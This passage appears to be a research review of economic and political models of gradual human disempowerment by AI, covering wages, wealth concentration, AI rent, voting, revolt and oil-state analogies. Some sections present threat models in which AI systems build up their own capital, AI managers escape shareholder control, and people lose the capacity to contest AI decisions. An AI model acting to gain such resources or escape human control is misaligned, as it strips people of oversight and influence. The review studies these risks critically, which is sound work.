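Dawid and Neugart put wages and competition back in. They simulated one industry with 300 workers, in which every firm has to perform 11 tasks. Each quarter, a firm uses the latest prices and wages to decide which tasks to give to machines. It tries to hire people for the rest, and uses machines for any tasks it can't fill. After 400 simulated quarters, Dawid and Neugart made machines 2% more productive on average and measured the effects 25 years later.

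With the number of firms fixed at 25, better machines raised profits, reduced the labour share and slightly lowered the average real wage. This happened because consumers in the model spend a fixed sum on the industry's product, so its total revenue can't change, and anything firms save on wages and machines becomes profit.

When Dawid and Neugart allowed new firms to enter, competitors joined the market until the extra profit was gone. Their additional output lowered prices enough to raise the average real wage, even though nominal wages fell. Demand for labour also fell. Since total spending was fixed, labour's share of it must have fallen too. This is another case in which employed workers can buy more while workers as a whole receive a smaller share of income.

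The results also depended on whether the technology made workers or machines more productive. When it made workers 2% more productive and the number of firms was fixed, the labour share and real wages both rose, and firms moved some tasks back from machines to people.

In Dawid and Neugart's model, the same automation can raise or lower real wages, depending on whether competition forces firms to pass the savings on to customers. They conclude that governments can protect real wages by making it easier for firms to enter a market. But competition among the firms that use AI may not be enough if one company supplies the AI, because that company could keep the savings for itself. The model rules this out by assuming that firms rent their machines in a competitive market. It also assumes a fixed consumer budget, so job losses can't reduce total spending.

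### Do new industries replace the lost jobs?

Spending can change in the Keynes + Schumpeter (K+S) family of ABMs. These models are named after John Maynard Keynes, who argued that total spending determines employment, and Joseph Schumpeter, who described growth as innovators displacing older firms. *Technological paradigms, labour creation and destruction in a multi-sector agent-based model* (Dosi, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) extends the family to include industries that appear and disappear.

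In their model, a few firms that make machines take the risk of looking for radical innovations. When one succeeds, its better machines spread to other producers, and this process innovation destroys jobs because those producers need fewer workers for the same output. The new technology can also make new consumer products possible. More complex products take more stages to make, so new industries hire people. Households buy basic goods first and save up for luxuries, so the new industries can grow only if enough people can afford what they sell.

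Higher productivity can either raise spending, through lower prices or higher wages, or reduce it by putting people out of work. In the simulations, job creation and destruction roughly balance, and technology never puts everyone out of work.

Dosi and colleagues attribute this result largely to a "Fordist" labour market, in which wages rise with productivity and rules restrict hiring and firing. They compare this market to Western economies between the Second World War and the late 1970s, and warn against applying the result to other periods. In the published version, Dosi, Roventini and Virgillito (2022) added a "competitive" labour market to represent more recent conditions. In that market, the economy tends to lose more jobs than it creates, because what it can produce no longer matches what people can buy.

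This result is important for gradual disempowerment because it suggests that labour institutions can determine whether the same kind of technical change leads to lasting unemployment. But people have to keep those institutions in place, and Kulveit and colleagues expect workers to lose the leverage to do so as employers need them less. The comparison between two labour markets can't show whether automation would turn the first into the second. The hopeful result also depends on people, not AI, doing most of the work in complex new industries.

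Other ABMs differ on whether new jobs replace the ones lost. Dawid and Neugart describe a model by Filippo Bertani and colleagues in which firms buy software and other digital products that raise their productivity. Unemployment emerges in the long run because the digital sector creates too few jobs to replace those lost elsewhere. In a model by Ben Vermeulen and colleagues, robots hold wages back at first, but new sectors then run short of workers and push wages up. The results differ mostly because of how many workers a new sector needs, which each group of modellers has to specify in some form.

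### How people lose skills they no longer use

Researchers use another group of ABMs to study polarisation, in which middle-skilled jobs decline while high- and low-skilled jobs grow. Mellacher and Scheuer (2020) extended a K+S model to include engineers, administrators and labourers, and reproduced this pattern. Their assumptions make this result unsurprising. As Bordot and Lorentz point out, they assumed that technical change works against administrators, the middle group. They also gave everyone in a group the same skills, and let retraining move up at most 1.5% of unemployed people in each period.

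Bordot and Lorentz tested whether polarisation would appear without such an assumption. They gave each person six kinds of skill, with starting levels based on US occupational data. Firms try to automate whichever task costs them most, whoever does it. Complex tasks are expensive but hard to automate, so firms often succeed first with simpler ones. The table shows the average results of 50 simulations. The Gini index measures inequality among people with jobs, from 0 if all earn the same to 1 if one person earns everything.

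| | No automation | Slow automation | Fast automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment rate | 62% | 47% | 40% |
| Labour productivity | 1,333 | 1,731 | 2,181 |
| Median real wage | 747 | 752 | 944 |
| Gini index | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Median skill index | 4.7 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

In the simulation, skills polarised only with automation. Wages polarised about as much without it, although automation made them more unequal overall. With fast automation, productivity was 64% higher than without it, but the median wage was only 26% higher. The share of income paid as wages fell by about 10 percentage points over the run, but stayed between 82% and 85% without automation.

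Employment falls because workers lose skills over time. When a firm automates a task, its workers stop practising it and slowly forget how to do it. If the firm later dismisses them, they may no longer qualify for jobs at other firms that still expect people to do that task. An equilibrium model in which skills are fixed can't produce this effect. The loss of skills could also make automation hard to reverse, because fewer people would know how to do the job if the machines stopped working.

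The size of the effect is much less convincing than the mechanism. Even without automation, 38% of people in the model have no job, far more than in any rich economy. Bordot and Lorentz also made it hard for people to find work, because wages in money terms never fall and someone who falls slightly short on a single skill can't apply for a job. In the equilibrium models, wages usually fall far enough to get most people back to work. Real labour markets are probably somewhere in between, so the 22-point fall in employment is not a forecast. However, the program also replaces anyone who has been unemployed for five periods with a newcomer whose skills are in demand, which probably makes the long-run damage look smaller.

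### When workers are also the customers

As in the earlier example of closure, a falling labour share can reduce total spending even if nobody loses a job, because capital owners spend a smaller share of their income than workers do. Suppose households spend 85% of wages and 35% of capital income. If output is 100 and the labour share is 60%, consumption is 0.85 × 60 + 0.35 × 40, or 65. The other 35 is investment and other spending, such as government purchases. If automation then cuts the labour share to 45%, about as far as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, consumption falls to 57.5.

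If investment rises by 7.5 to fill the gap, output stays at 100. If other spending stays at 35, firms sell only 92.5 and reduce production to match. Households then earn less, so they spend less, and sales fall to 88.2 and then 85.7. The decline stops when output reaches about 82.4, which is 35 / (1 − 0.575).

| | Before automation | Investment fills the gap | Output follows demand |
|---|---|---|---|
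| Output | 100 | 100 | 82.4 |
| Wages | 60 | 45 | 37.1 |
| Capital income | 40 | 55 | 45.3 |

Workers lose 25% of their income in the first case and 38% in the second. ABM modellers also make this choice of closure, when they write the rules for how firms invest and how governments respond to a slump. The example leaves out the extra output that automation makes possible, which makes the gap larger. At these spending rates, investment and other spending would have to rise from 35 to about 56 to buy all the extra GDP in that extreme scenario. Heavy investment in AI could supply some of that, at least for a while.

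Borrowing can also hide the gap for a time. To track that borrowing, a modeller needs stock-flow consistency, an accounting rule by which every payment has a payer and a recipient, and every financial asset is someone else's debt. Carvalho and Di Guilmi (2019), in *Technological unemployment and income inequality*, built an ABM of this kind. Technical progress puts people out of work, and households can borrow to keep spending but have less to spend on goods as they repay their debts. In the model, technological unemployment could destabilise the economy, and inequality did more harm to growth when profits took a larger share of income. The effect of taxes and transfers depended strongly on how households behaved and which institutions the model included.

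Their results do not show that automation would cause a slump in a real economy. They kept output below what the existing machines could produce, so spending determined output throughout. They also left matching the model more closely to real data for later work. The model does suggest that trouble might arrive late, because households can keep buying for some time after their wages stop supporting that spending.

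In the example above, owners as a group gain from automation even after the slump, with capital income of 45.3 compared with 40 before. Restoring the labour share to 60% would bring output back but leave them worse off, so their need for customers gives them no collective reason to protect wages. That changes if weak sales also discourage investment. If other spending fell from 35 to 30 because firms with idle machines saw no reason to buy more, output would drop to 70.6 and capital income to 38.8, slightly less than before automation. Owners would then have a shared interest in higher wages, although each firm would still save money by automating its own jobs.

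## Who owns the automated economy in these models?

If everyone owned an equal part of the capital, a falling labour share would change where people's income came from but not how much they received. Suppose ten people share an output of 100 and earn equal wages, and automation cuts the labour share from 60% to 45%. If each person owns a tenth of the capital, each receives 10 before and after. If one person owns all of it, that person's income rises from 46 to 59.5, while each of the other nine's falls from 6 to 4.5. A modeller therefore has to know who owns the capital, and whether automation changes that, to judge how automation affects people's economic position.

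### How automation raises the return on wealth

In a textbook growth model, automation has no lasting effect on the rate of return that owners earn. Better machines raise the return for a while, so households save more and firms add machines until the return falls back to where it started. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) adds the assumption that households occasionally lose their entire fortune, which stands for the many ways families fail to keep their money or pass it on. Because of these losses, households never build up enough capital to push the return all the way back down, so automation raises it permanently.

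In the simplest version of the model, a fortune grows each year at a rate of (r − ρ)/σ until the family loses it. Here r is the return on wealth, ρ is the rate at which households discount the future, and σ measures how reluctant they are to shift spending from one year to another. If families lose their fortunes at a rate of p per year, the concentration of wealth at the top is

1/ζ = (r − ρ)/(σp)

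A higher 1/ζ means that a few very large fortunes hold more of the wealth. If σ is 2, p is 4.5% and the gap between the return and the discount rate is 1.8 percentage points, a fortune grows by 0.9% a year and 1/ζ is 0.2. If the gap widens to 2.7 points, 1/ζ rises to 0.3. In equilibrium, 1/ζ equals capital's share of income after depreciation, so automation that raises capital's share also concentrates wealth.

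Moll and colleagues then applied a version with risky investments to the United States between 1980 and 2014. They attributed the entire fall in the labour share to the automation of routine jobs, which raised capital's share from 34.5% to 42.8%. Their measure of top-income concentration rose from 0.54 to 0.65, which means the richest tenth of the top 1% would receive about 45% of that group's income, up from about 35%. In this version, households in the bottom half lost 5 to 10% of their income, while the top 0.1% gained 55%. With the same automation, incomes in the textbook model rose by 10 to 18% at every level.

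The difference comes from how easily the economy can add capital, which also explained much of the wage growth in Lennox and Dixon's model of Australia. The modelled rise in concentration is 70 to 75% of the actual rise in the United States. But Moll and colleagues recognise that other forces, such as higher mark-ups, also lowered the labour share, so automation's contribution is probably smaller.

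AI may affect different workers than earlier automation did. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, adapts the same model to the United Kingdom. About 60% of British workers at the 90th percentile of income work in occupations highly exposed to AI, compared with 15% at the 10th percentile. The best-paid workers also own the most wealth and hold more of it in shares.

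The table shows the changes in the model. The Gini index now measures inequality in wealth as well as in wages.

| | Earlier automation | AI | AI, when firms choose how much to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage Gini | +0.021 | −0.017 | −0.039 |
| Wealth Gini | +0.069 | +0.072 | +0.137 |
| Capital's share of income | +5.5 points | +5.5 points | +10.2 points |
| Output | +9.6% | +10.6% | +20.7% |
| Average wage | +0.2% | +0.2% | −0.5% |

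AI narrows the wage gap because it takes over tasks from well-paid people, but many of them gain more from their investments than they lose in pay. Measuring only wages would therefore miss the widening gap in wealth. That gap widens by nearly twice as much when firms choose how much AI to use, because replacing a highly paid worker saves more money than replacing a low-paid one.

The size of these changes depends on strong assumptions. For the middle column, Rockall and colleagues assumed that AI would raise capital's share by as much as earlier automation did. For the last column, they assumed that the cost of adopting AI would fall by 80%, as the price of industrial robots had. They also allowed only 10% of households to invest in business capital, so most of the gains had to go to a minority. The opposite movements of wages and wealth are more convincing than the exact numbers because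 they follow from who does the exposed jobs and who owns the shares.

### A simulated economy with 2,000 households

Leonard Wossnig, a computer scientist at University College London, tracked ownership household by household in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*. His agent-based model follows 2,000 households for 600 periods. Its accounts are stock-flow consistent, and every share in the capital stock belongs to a household, the state or a foreign owner. During the simulation, machines go from doing half of all tasks to doing about 95%.

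Wealth becomes concentrated because some households earn better returns than others and keep doing so. The spread in returns is about 5 percentage points, and 92% of a household's advantage carries over from one period to the next. A household that beats the average by 5 points can expect to beat it by 4.6 points in the next period and then by 4.2. Over ten periods, this makes it about 40% richer than a household that started with the same wealth and earned average returns. Each period, newcomers with little wealth replace 2% of households, which stops wealth from becoming ever more concentrated.

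Without any government, the wealth Gini ends at about 0.63, and the richest 1% of households own about 24% of household wealth. With a 30% income tax and a universal basic income, the Gini is still about 0.58, because the tax takes part of people's income but leaves their existing wealth alone. A wealth tax lowers it to about 0.15. The state collects this tax every period, partly in shares, so large fortunes can't keep compounding.

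Most of the reduction in the Gini comes from the first percentage point of wealth tax, which lowers it to about 0.19. A 2% rate lowers it to 0.15, and higher rates don't reduce it any further. The tax has this effect even though households in the model avoid some of it and move wealth abroad. At a 5% rate, they hold about 7.6% of their wealth offshore, but counting that wealth barely changes the Gini.

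A real wealth tax would probably have a smaller effect than the one in this model. Here the state takes shares at book value, which is the accounting value of the underlying capital rather than its market price. The transfer doesn't depress share prices, and nobody has to sell a business in a hurry to pay the tax. Wossnig therefore treats the effect as an upper limit. Automation in his model also follows a fixed schedule, whatever the tax rate.

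Rockall and colleagues found a much worse trade-off when they let firms respond. They taxed firms' use of capital at 15% and paid the revenue to households as a basic income. This lowered the wealth Gini by only 0.037 but cut output by 27%, which was more than AI had added. The two taxes are different, so the results don't contradict each other. But a modeller who fixes the pace of automation in advance can't find out whether a tax would slow it.

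The Gini of 0.63 also doesn't show that automation concentrated wealth, because the households started with a Gini of about 0.6. The spread in returns matters more. The Gini ended at 0.44 when Wossnig reduced the spread to 3 points and at 0.75 when he raised it to 7.

The Gini of 0.15 compares households only with each other, so it doesn't show how much of the economy ordinary people own. If the state owned 90% of the capital and households shared the rest equally, the Gini would be zero. In the simulation, a state that taxes enough runs surpluses, buys shares with them and eventually owns most of the capital. Its fund grows to between five and seven times annual output per person. But if the state promises a basic income and taxes income at only 15%, its debts grow without limit.

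A state fund of this kind could pay every household a dividend, but it wouldn't remove the dependence on government that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

Wossnig also tested later start dates for the wealth tax and found that longer delays left more inequality at the end of the simulation. He calls this hysteresis, but a later tax has less time to work before the simulation stops, so the result doesn't show that the inequality would be permanent.

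### When another country owns the AI

In the first version of the model, all capital earns income in the same way. Wossnig built a second version that separates robots from AI. Any manufacturer can build more robots, and any company can rent similar chips, so competition drives down the profit from owning robots or chips. A leading AI model is harder to copy. A company might spend £80 on providing an AI service, including a normal return for its investors, and charge £100 because customers have no equally good alternative. The £20 difference is its AI rent.

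In the second version, this rent is a quarter of the value that AI and cognitive workers produce together, or about 13% of the country's output. Wossnig mainly considers a country like the United Kingdom, which imports its AI. British firms pay the rent to a foreign company as a licence fee, which they can deduct from their profits, so little of it is subject to corporate tax. The foreign company uses the money to buy British assets and eventually owns about 70% of the country's capital.

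The table shows how different taxes change the result.

| Policy | Revenue from capital and AI, as a share of output | Foreign share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on robots or AI | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on the rent as it leaves, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

A robot tax is easy to collect because the robots have to be where the work is, but it doesn't capture the rent. The two taxes on AI income do, which leaves the foreign company with less to spend on British assets. But if the company responds to the lower after-tax rent by offering less AI in the country, output could drop to about 78% of its level without the tax.

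The 70% figure depends heavily on this version's assumption that the country doesn't trade goods, which means the foreign company can't spend its rent on British goods and has to buy assets. When Wossnig let the company take all of the rent home as goods, it ended up owning none of the capital. Residents kept what they had, but the country invested less and output was about a quarter lower. He considers it plausible that the company would take about half of the rent home, so 70% is one end of a range and not his best estimate.

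The result also depends on the existence of a lasting rent. In the first version, which has no AI rent, foreigners who start with 60% of the capital own less than 5% by about period 170, because domestic savers and the state buy most of the new shares. In the second version, foreign ownership also falls towards zero if competition from freely available AI models removes the rent, but it reaches 82% if AI companies gain more power over prices as automation spreads. Wossnig assumed the size of the rent rather than estimating it. He describes it as a bet on a future market, since the leading AI companies don't yet earn steady profits.

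If the AI company is domestic, ownership stays in the country but wealth is less equal, with a Gini of about 0.60 compared with 0.54 when the company is foreign. Shareholders receive the rent in proportion to their holdings, so the richest tenth's share of wealth rises while the top 1%'s share stays about the same. A country that imports its AI looks more equal partly because the recipients of the rent live abroad. Its residents can therefore lose control of the economy while its Gini falls.

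### Saving before AI arrives

People who expect ownership to matter more in future have a reason to start saving now. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, modelled what happens if households believe that AI will one day replace all human labour. On that day, control over the AI workers, and the wages they earn, goes to households according to their wealth. A household's share is proportional to

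(k_i/K)^λ

where k_i is its wealth, K is average wealth and λ sets how much wealth matters. If λ is 1, a household with twice as much wealth as another gets twice as much AI labour. If λ is 2, it gets four times as much.

With λ at 1, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, depending on when households expect AI to arrive. If every household instead receives the same amount of AI labour, the rate is about 3%. Rates rise because nobody wants to lend money that could buy a larger share of the future economy. Households also begin by saving around 80% of the economy's output, which Maresca admits is extreme.

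Because the households are identical, they all save the same amount and end up with equal shares, so they gain nothing from the consumption they gave up. The model is useful for studying the pressure to accumulate wealth, but it can't show who would end up with the most. In a real economy, a family that spends its whole income on rent and food would have nothing left to save. The model also assumes that wealth will determine who controls AI.

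### Would owning capital keep people in charge?

Some people expect today's owners to keep their relative wealth. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument from the blog No Set Gauge that AI would give everyone equally good investment advice. Everyone's capital would then grow at the same rate, and inequality would stay as it was when AI took over the work.

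Wossnig's results suggest that equal returns alone wouldn't freeze inequality. When he made returns more similar, wealth became more equal than it had been at the start, because workers in his model save part of their wages and buy shares, and newcomers who start with little replace some of the rich. For inequality to stay the same, families would have to pass on their fortunes intact and wages would have to be too low to save from.

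Beren Millidge doubts that the owners would keep their position. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, he compares them to the landed aristocracy, as Kulveit and colleagues do. Before the industrial revolution, nearly all capital was land, but factories and railways then earned far more. Much of the gain went to newcomers, who often started with a small loan and reinvested their profits. Within one or two centuries, the landowners had become a minor force, even in countries where nobody had overthrown them.

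Millidge thinks landowners would have found it hard to sell their fields and buy a piece of every new business. Even today, index funds mostly hold large, established companies, and an ordinary investor can't buy into every start-up. Landowners also knew what a field would yield, so they could charge tenant farmers almost everything it produced beyond what the farmers needed to live. But they couldn't judge what a factory on the same land would earn, so the industrialist kept more of the profit. Millidge expects people to have the same difficulty with businesses run by AI, which would let AI systems build up their own capital.

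Even small losses add up. If the original owners lose 1% of their share in each round of investment, they have half of it left after 69 rounds. If they lose half each time, which Millidge considers closer to how real economies work, they have less than 1% left after seven. This assumes that nothing flows back to them. Suppose instead that people lose 1% of their holdings to AI systems in each round, while taxes and purchases return 4% of what the AI systems hold. People's share would then settle at 80%, because 1% of 80 equals 4% of 20. The outcome therefore depends on both flows, and Millidge mainly discusses the losses.

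He also argues that shareholders have limited control over the companies they own. Managers know far more about the business and care more about each decision, while an investor with shares in hundreds of companies has little reason to watch any one of them closely. AI managers who think faster than their shareholders would widen this gap. People could therefore lose practical control while still legally owning everything.

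Readers of the essay raised two objections. The first was that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. This is evidence against absolute disempowerment but not against relative disempowerment, and Millidge himself expects most people to live better than they do now. The second, stronger objection was that the industrialists worked for themselves, whereas successfully aligned AI systems would work for their owners. It would be as if the aristocrats had owned most of the capital and most of the new industrialists had been devoted to making them richer.

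The models can't settle this dispute, partly because most of them leave out the difficulties that Millidge describes. The first version of Wossnig's model has only one kind of share, so anyone who owns part of the old economy, including a state fund, automatically owns part of the new one. Owning a share also only means receiving income from it, since the model has no managers who could ignore the shareholders.

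The second version comes closer to Millidge's story. Residents can buy shares in machines and buildings but not in the AI model that earns the rent, and the AI model's owner gradually buys up the machines and buildings. But that owner is a foreign company, which belongs to people. Every owner in this section's models is ultimately a person or a state, so capital can move between groups of people, but the models don't allow people as a whole to lose it to AI.

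## Can a simulation represent the loss of political influence?

Wossnig's simulated government keeps paying a basic income however little its citizens earn, and Korinek and colleagues leave politics out of their model. Neither simulation can show people losing political influence, meaning how much their wishes change what the state does. To show that, a modeller needs one equation for how people's economic position affects government policy and another for how policy affects their economic position.

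Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, describe such a loop in words. High inequality weakens democracy by giving elites more influence and making the public more discontented, and a weakened democracy is less able to reduce inequality. They expect that a shock such as mass displacement of workers by AI could speed up this loop and leave society in a new equilibrium, with wider income gaps and less political influence for ordinary people.

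"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that losing income reduces people's political influence and that losing influence reduces their income further, but it doesn't estimate how strong either effect is. The total loss depends on those strengths. Suppose each point of income share that people lose lowers their influence by half a point, and each point of lost influence lowers their income share by another half point. An initial loss of 10 points of income share then leads to a further loss of 2.5 points, then about 0.6, and the total settles at about 13.3. If both effects are one for one, every round of losses is as large as the last, and the losses continue until people have no income share or influence left.

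### Votes

The textbook median-voter model has a link in the opposite direction. A government taxes all income at the same rate, t, and shares the money equally. Taxation also wastes t²/2 of the country's income, because people work and invest less. A voter with income y, in a country where the average is Y, ends up with

(1 − t)y + (t − t²/2)Y

This is highest when t = 1 − y/Y, so people with lower incomes want higher taxes. In a majority vote, the median-income voter's preferred rate wins. If she earns 80% of the average, the tax is 20%. If automation reduces her income to 40% of the average, the tax rises to 60%.

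Democracy automatically offsets much of the damage in this model because the model gives every person one vote whose effect never changes. Money can't buy policy, and no government ignores an election, so people can lose their jobs without losing any political influence.

Real governments respond differently to similar levels of inequality. In *Crisis without Collapse*, Ova (2026) compares OECD Gini indices for 2019. Before taxes and transfers, the index was 0.505 in the United States, 0.508 in the United Kingdom and 0.512 in Finland. After taxes and transfers, it was 0.395, 0.366 and 0.273 respectively. Ova cautions that the first three figures are so close partly because the countries differ in pensions and employment. Even so, a model that predicted redistribution from inequality alone would miss most of the difference between the United States and Finland.

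Voters also need to understand what a government is doing to hold it to account, and people learn a lot about the world from their jobs. In the formal model in *The Division of Understanding* (2026), automation changes what voters know even if every displaced worker finds another job, because the new job requires different knowledge. Firms in the model put AI wherever it frees the most labour. In some cases, using AI elsewhere would produce the same output and leave the public better informed, but firms have no reason to do so. The median-voter formula leaves this out because every voter in it knows exactly which tax rate suits them.

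### Money

The simplest way to add lobbying is to treat policy as a weighted average of what different groups want. Suppose the median voter wants a 60% tax and the owners of capital want none. If each side has a weight of one half, the tax is 30%. If the owners' weight grows with their share of income, automation raises that share and the tax falls. The lower tax raises their share of income after tax, which gives them more weight. This produces Bell and Korinek's loop, but the modeller has to decide how much weight a given amount of money buys.

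*Navigating the Lobbying Landscape* (Giachini, Ciambezi and colleagues, 2025) simulates an earlier step, in which lobbyists with limited budgets try to change the opinions of people who also influence each other. Under some settings the lobbyists could take full control of opinion, while under others peer influence split the population into opposing camps. Lobbyists did better by spending early when peer influence mattered most, and late when lobbying dominated. Giachini and colleagues left testing the model against real lobbying strategies to later work. The model also covers opinions and not laws, so it can't supply the missing weight.

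The best-known attempt to measure that weight is by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. According to the USC Bedrosian Center's *Effect of Average American on U.S. Government's Policies*, they examined 1,779 national policy issues from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that the average American's preferences had a "near-zero" effect on policy. They used the estimated opinions of people with median incomes to represent average citizens, and those of people at the 90th income percentile to represent economic elites.

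The result depends on which groups the statistical model includes. According to a critique by Bashir (2015), average citizens, elites and interest groups each seem to have a significant positive effect when the model includes only one of them. The effect of average citizens nearly disappears when it includes all three. That could mean that ordinary people get what they want only when richer people want it too. But an effect can also shrink this way because two measurements are correlated. When average citizens and elites agree on a proposal, its outcome can't show whose opinion mattered, so the estimate depends on the cases where they differ. Any error in measuring what average citizens want can then make their influence look smaller and the influence of elites, whose opinions are similar, look larger.

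Even a perfect version of this estimate would be of limited use for simulating disempowerment. Most American adults in those two decades made their living from work, and employers needed them. The data can show how much influence people had under those conditions, but not how much they would keep if employers no longer needed them.

### The threat of revolt

People can also influence a government because it fears them. Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson modelled an elite that shares its income when the public might otherwise take over. In Ova's summary, the elite redistributes just enough to prevent a revolution.

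A made-up example shows how automation could change this calculation. An economy produces 100 units of output. If a revolt succeeds, the public gets the 70 units left after the fighting destroys 30, and if it fails, the public gets nothing. People therefore do not revolt as long as their wages and transfers total at least 70 multiplied by the chance of success.

| Income from work | Chance that a revolt succeeds | Expected gain from revolt | Transfer needed to prevent it |
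|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 35 | 0 |
| 10 | 50% | 35 | 25 |
| 10 | 10% | 7 | 0 |

When wages collapse but the public is still dangerous, the elite has to pay 25. If automated police also cut a revolt's chance of success to 10%, the elite pays nothing, and people live on 10. So the outcome for the public depends on whether AI weakens the threat of revolt before or after it removes wages. A modeller can estimate the fall in wages with the models already described, but nobody has comparable estimates for the odds of a revolt against an automated army.

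Acemoglu and Robinson also explain why elites gave people the vote instead of paying them. A revolutionary crowd eventually goes home, and elites then have little reason to keep a promise of future payments. Voting rights make the promise more credible because they let the public set taxes later. Ova cites a study by Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen of extensions of the vote between 1820 and 1938 as evidence. However, the new voters were also workers and potential soldiers throughout that period, so their experience can't show whether the vote would still give people influence if the threat of revolt had permanently disappeared.

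A slow decline may also fail to provoke anyone. In Ova's model, people compare their living standards with what they are used to, and they get used to less. After a sudden fall, the period in which a revolt is possible lasts for

(1/γ) × ln(Δ/ε)

Here Δ is the size of the fall, ε is the smallest loss that would make people join a revolt, and γ is the speed at which they adjust. Research on happiness suggests that people take 1.4 to 3.1 years to adjust to half of a loss. Ova calculates from this that the opportunity lasts roughly four to nine years.

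Suppose people get halfway used to a lower living standard in two years, and revolt if the loss they still feel reaches 5%. If living standards suddenly fall by 30%, the felt loss stays above 5% for about five years. If they instead fall by one percentage point a year for 30 years, people end up just as poor but never revolt, because they are only slightly behind in adjusting and the felt loss never exceeds about 3%.

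This neatly formalizes the worry about gradual change, but its numbers come from surveys of how satisfied people are, and someone can get used to a smaller income and still resent the government. The revolutions that Ova mentions as a good fit, such as those of 1917 and 1989, also all succeeded, so they don't show how many opportunities passed without a revolt or how many revolts happened without one.

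### What oil money does to governments

Oil states are the closest real example of governments that need little from their citizens. *Position* compares them to states living off AI taxes and describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia, where oil money has paid for a fairly high standard of living. Rulers often spend such money on the public to prevent unrest. The comparison therefore fits relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment.

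Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the idea on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He proposed several ways oil could protect a ruler. Low taxes give people less reason to demand a say, and generous spending buys support. A rich government can also pay for more police and soldiers. Growth based on oil may not bring the social and cultural changes that tend to accompany democracy.

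Ross estimated that depending on oil exports as much as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 lowered a country's score on a ten-point democracy scale by 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. The rentier theory predicts this difference, because farming employs many more people for the same export income and gives the state less revenue that is easy to collect. Countries that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were also more democratic. Including those taxes in the analysis reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%, which suggests that they account for some but not most of the effect.

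Oil did less harm to democracy in richer countries. In Ross's model, a discovery worth $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income per person is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000. He noted that large discoveries had no discernible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

These comparisons are weak because oil states differ from other countries in many ways besides oil. When Ross controlled for whether a country was on the Arabian Peninsula, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60%, though it remained statistically significant. The effect was no longer significant when he controlled for every fixed difference between countries.

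In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) assembled data going back to 1800 to test whether countries became less democratic as they came to rely more on natural resources. They found no such tendency, and many of their results suggested that resources helped democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depended on the period. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts, and the money went to the state. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without much oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so more than twice as often. Andersen and Ross also objected that comparing oil states only with their own past was misleading, because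 those states had become slightly more democratic while the rest of the world had changed much more.

Lall (2017) filled gaps in the data statistically and got results that support Andersen and Ross. Some scholars still attribute the pattern to events particular to the Middle East and North Africa. On balance, the evidence that oil income has had an effect since about 1980 seems fairly good, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Andersen and Ross estimated that when a country's annual oil income rises by one standard deviation ($2,618 per person), its democracy score falls over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the model dates the change in oil's effect to 1980, and by 4.7 points if it dates it to 1984. A modeller who applied these estimates to AI revenue could therefore make its political effect almost five times as large by choosing 1984 instead of 1980.

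Andersen and Ross suspect that even the larger figure is too low for autocracies, because the model averages them with democracies. According to other research they cite, oil income helps autocracies survive but has no average effect on countries that are already democratic. This seriously limits the comparison with AI, since many of the countries adopting AI fastest are democracies. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, whereas a state that automated those jobs could depend on its people even less.

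Who receives the money also matters. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) notes that mineral-rich economies tend to combine low labour shares with poor records of democratic freedom. But the state usually collects the resource income in those economies, so the pattern doesn't show that a low labour share is harmful by itself. If a foreign company keeps the AI rent, as in Wossnig's second version, workers lose income without their government gaining an independent source of income. Oil before nationalisation is the better comparison for that case, and the evidence of political harm there is weak.

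### Equations for losing control

Few simulations include political influence as something that can change. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026), "policy myopia" means attending to visible crises while neglecting slower dangers. Sahoo modelled what happens when institutions under this pressure hand more and more decisions to AI. People's capacity to challenge those decisions changes each year according to

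C_next = C × (1 − δD − αu)

C is the capacity and D is the share of decisions that people have delegated. The last term, u, is 1 in years when people don't use their capacity and 0 when they do. Delegation increases when AI systems make alarming events more prominent and when capacity falls, and this second effect completes the feedback loop.

Sahoo set δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, so capacity shrinks by 17% a year if people delegate everything and never use it. Only about 6% remains after 15 years. In the simulation, capacity takes 15 to 20 years to fall below the threshold where recovery is no longer feasible. With lower rates of decay this takes 40 to 50 years, and with higher rates 8 to 12. Common safeguards, such as a public register for contesting AI decisions, delay this but don't prevent it.

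Sahoo's equation multiplies last year's capacity by a number that is never above one, so capacity can only stay the same or fall, and changing δ and α can only change how fast it falls. Sahoo nonetheless treats the threshold's appearance at every setting as a sign of robustness. Sahoo also reports that a full redesign of institutions leads to recovery, which this equation can't produce.

In the model, institutions never rebuild lost capacity. If they rebuilt 5% of their missing capacity each year by training people, capacity would settle at about 23% even with complete delegation and disuse, instead of falling towards zero. If they rebuilt 17% a year, it would settle at 50%. The long-run outcome therefore depends on how quickly governments can restore expertise.

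| Part of the model | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Loss from delegation, 8% a year | Chosen from studies of outsourcing, privatisation and reliance on AI |
| Loss from disuse, 9% a year | Chosen from studies of forgetting in people and organisations |
| Effect of alarming news and lost capacity on delegation | Assumed direction, with no stated formula |
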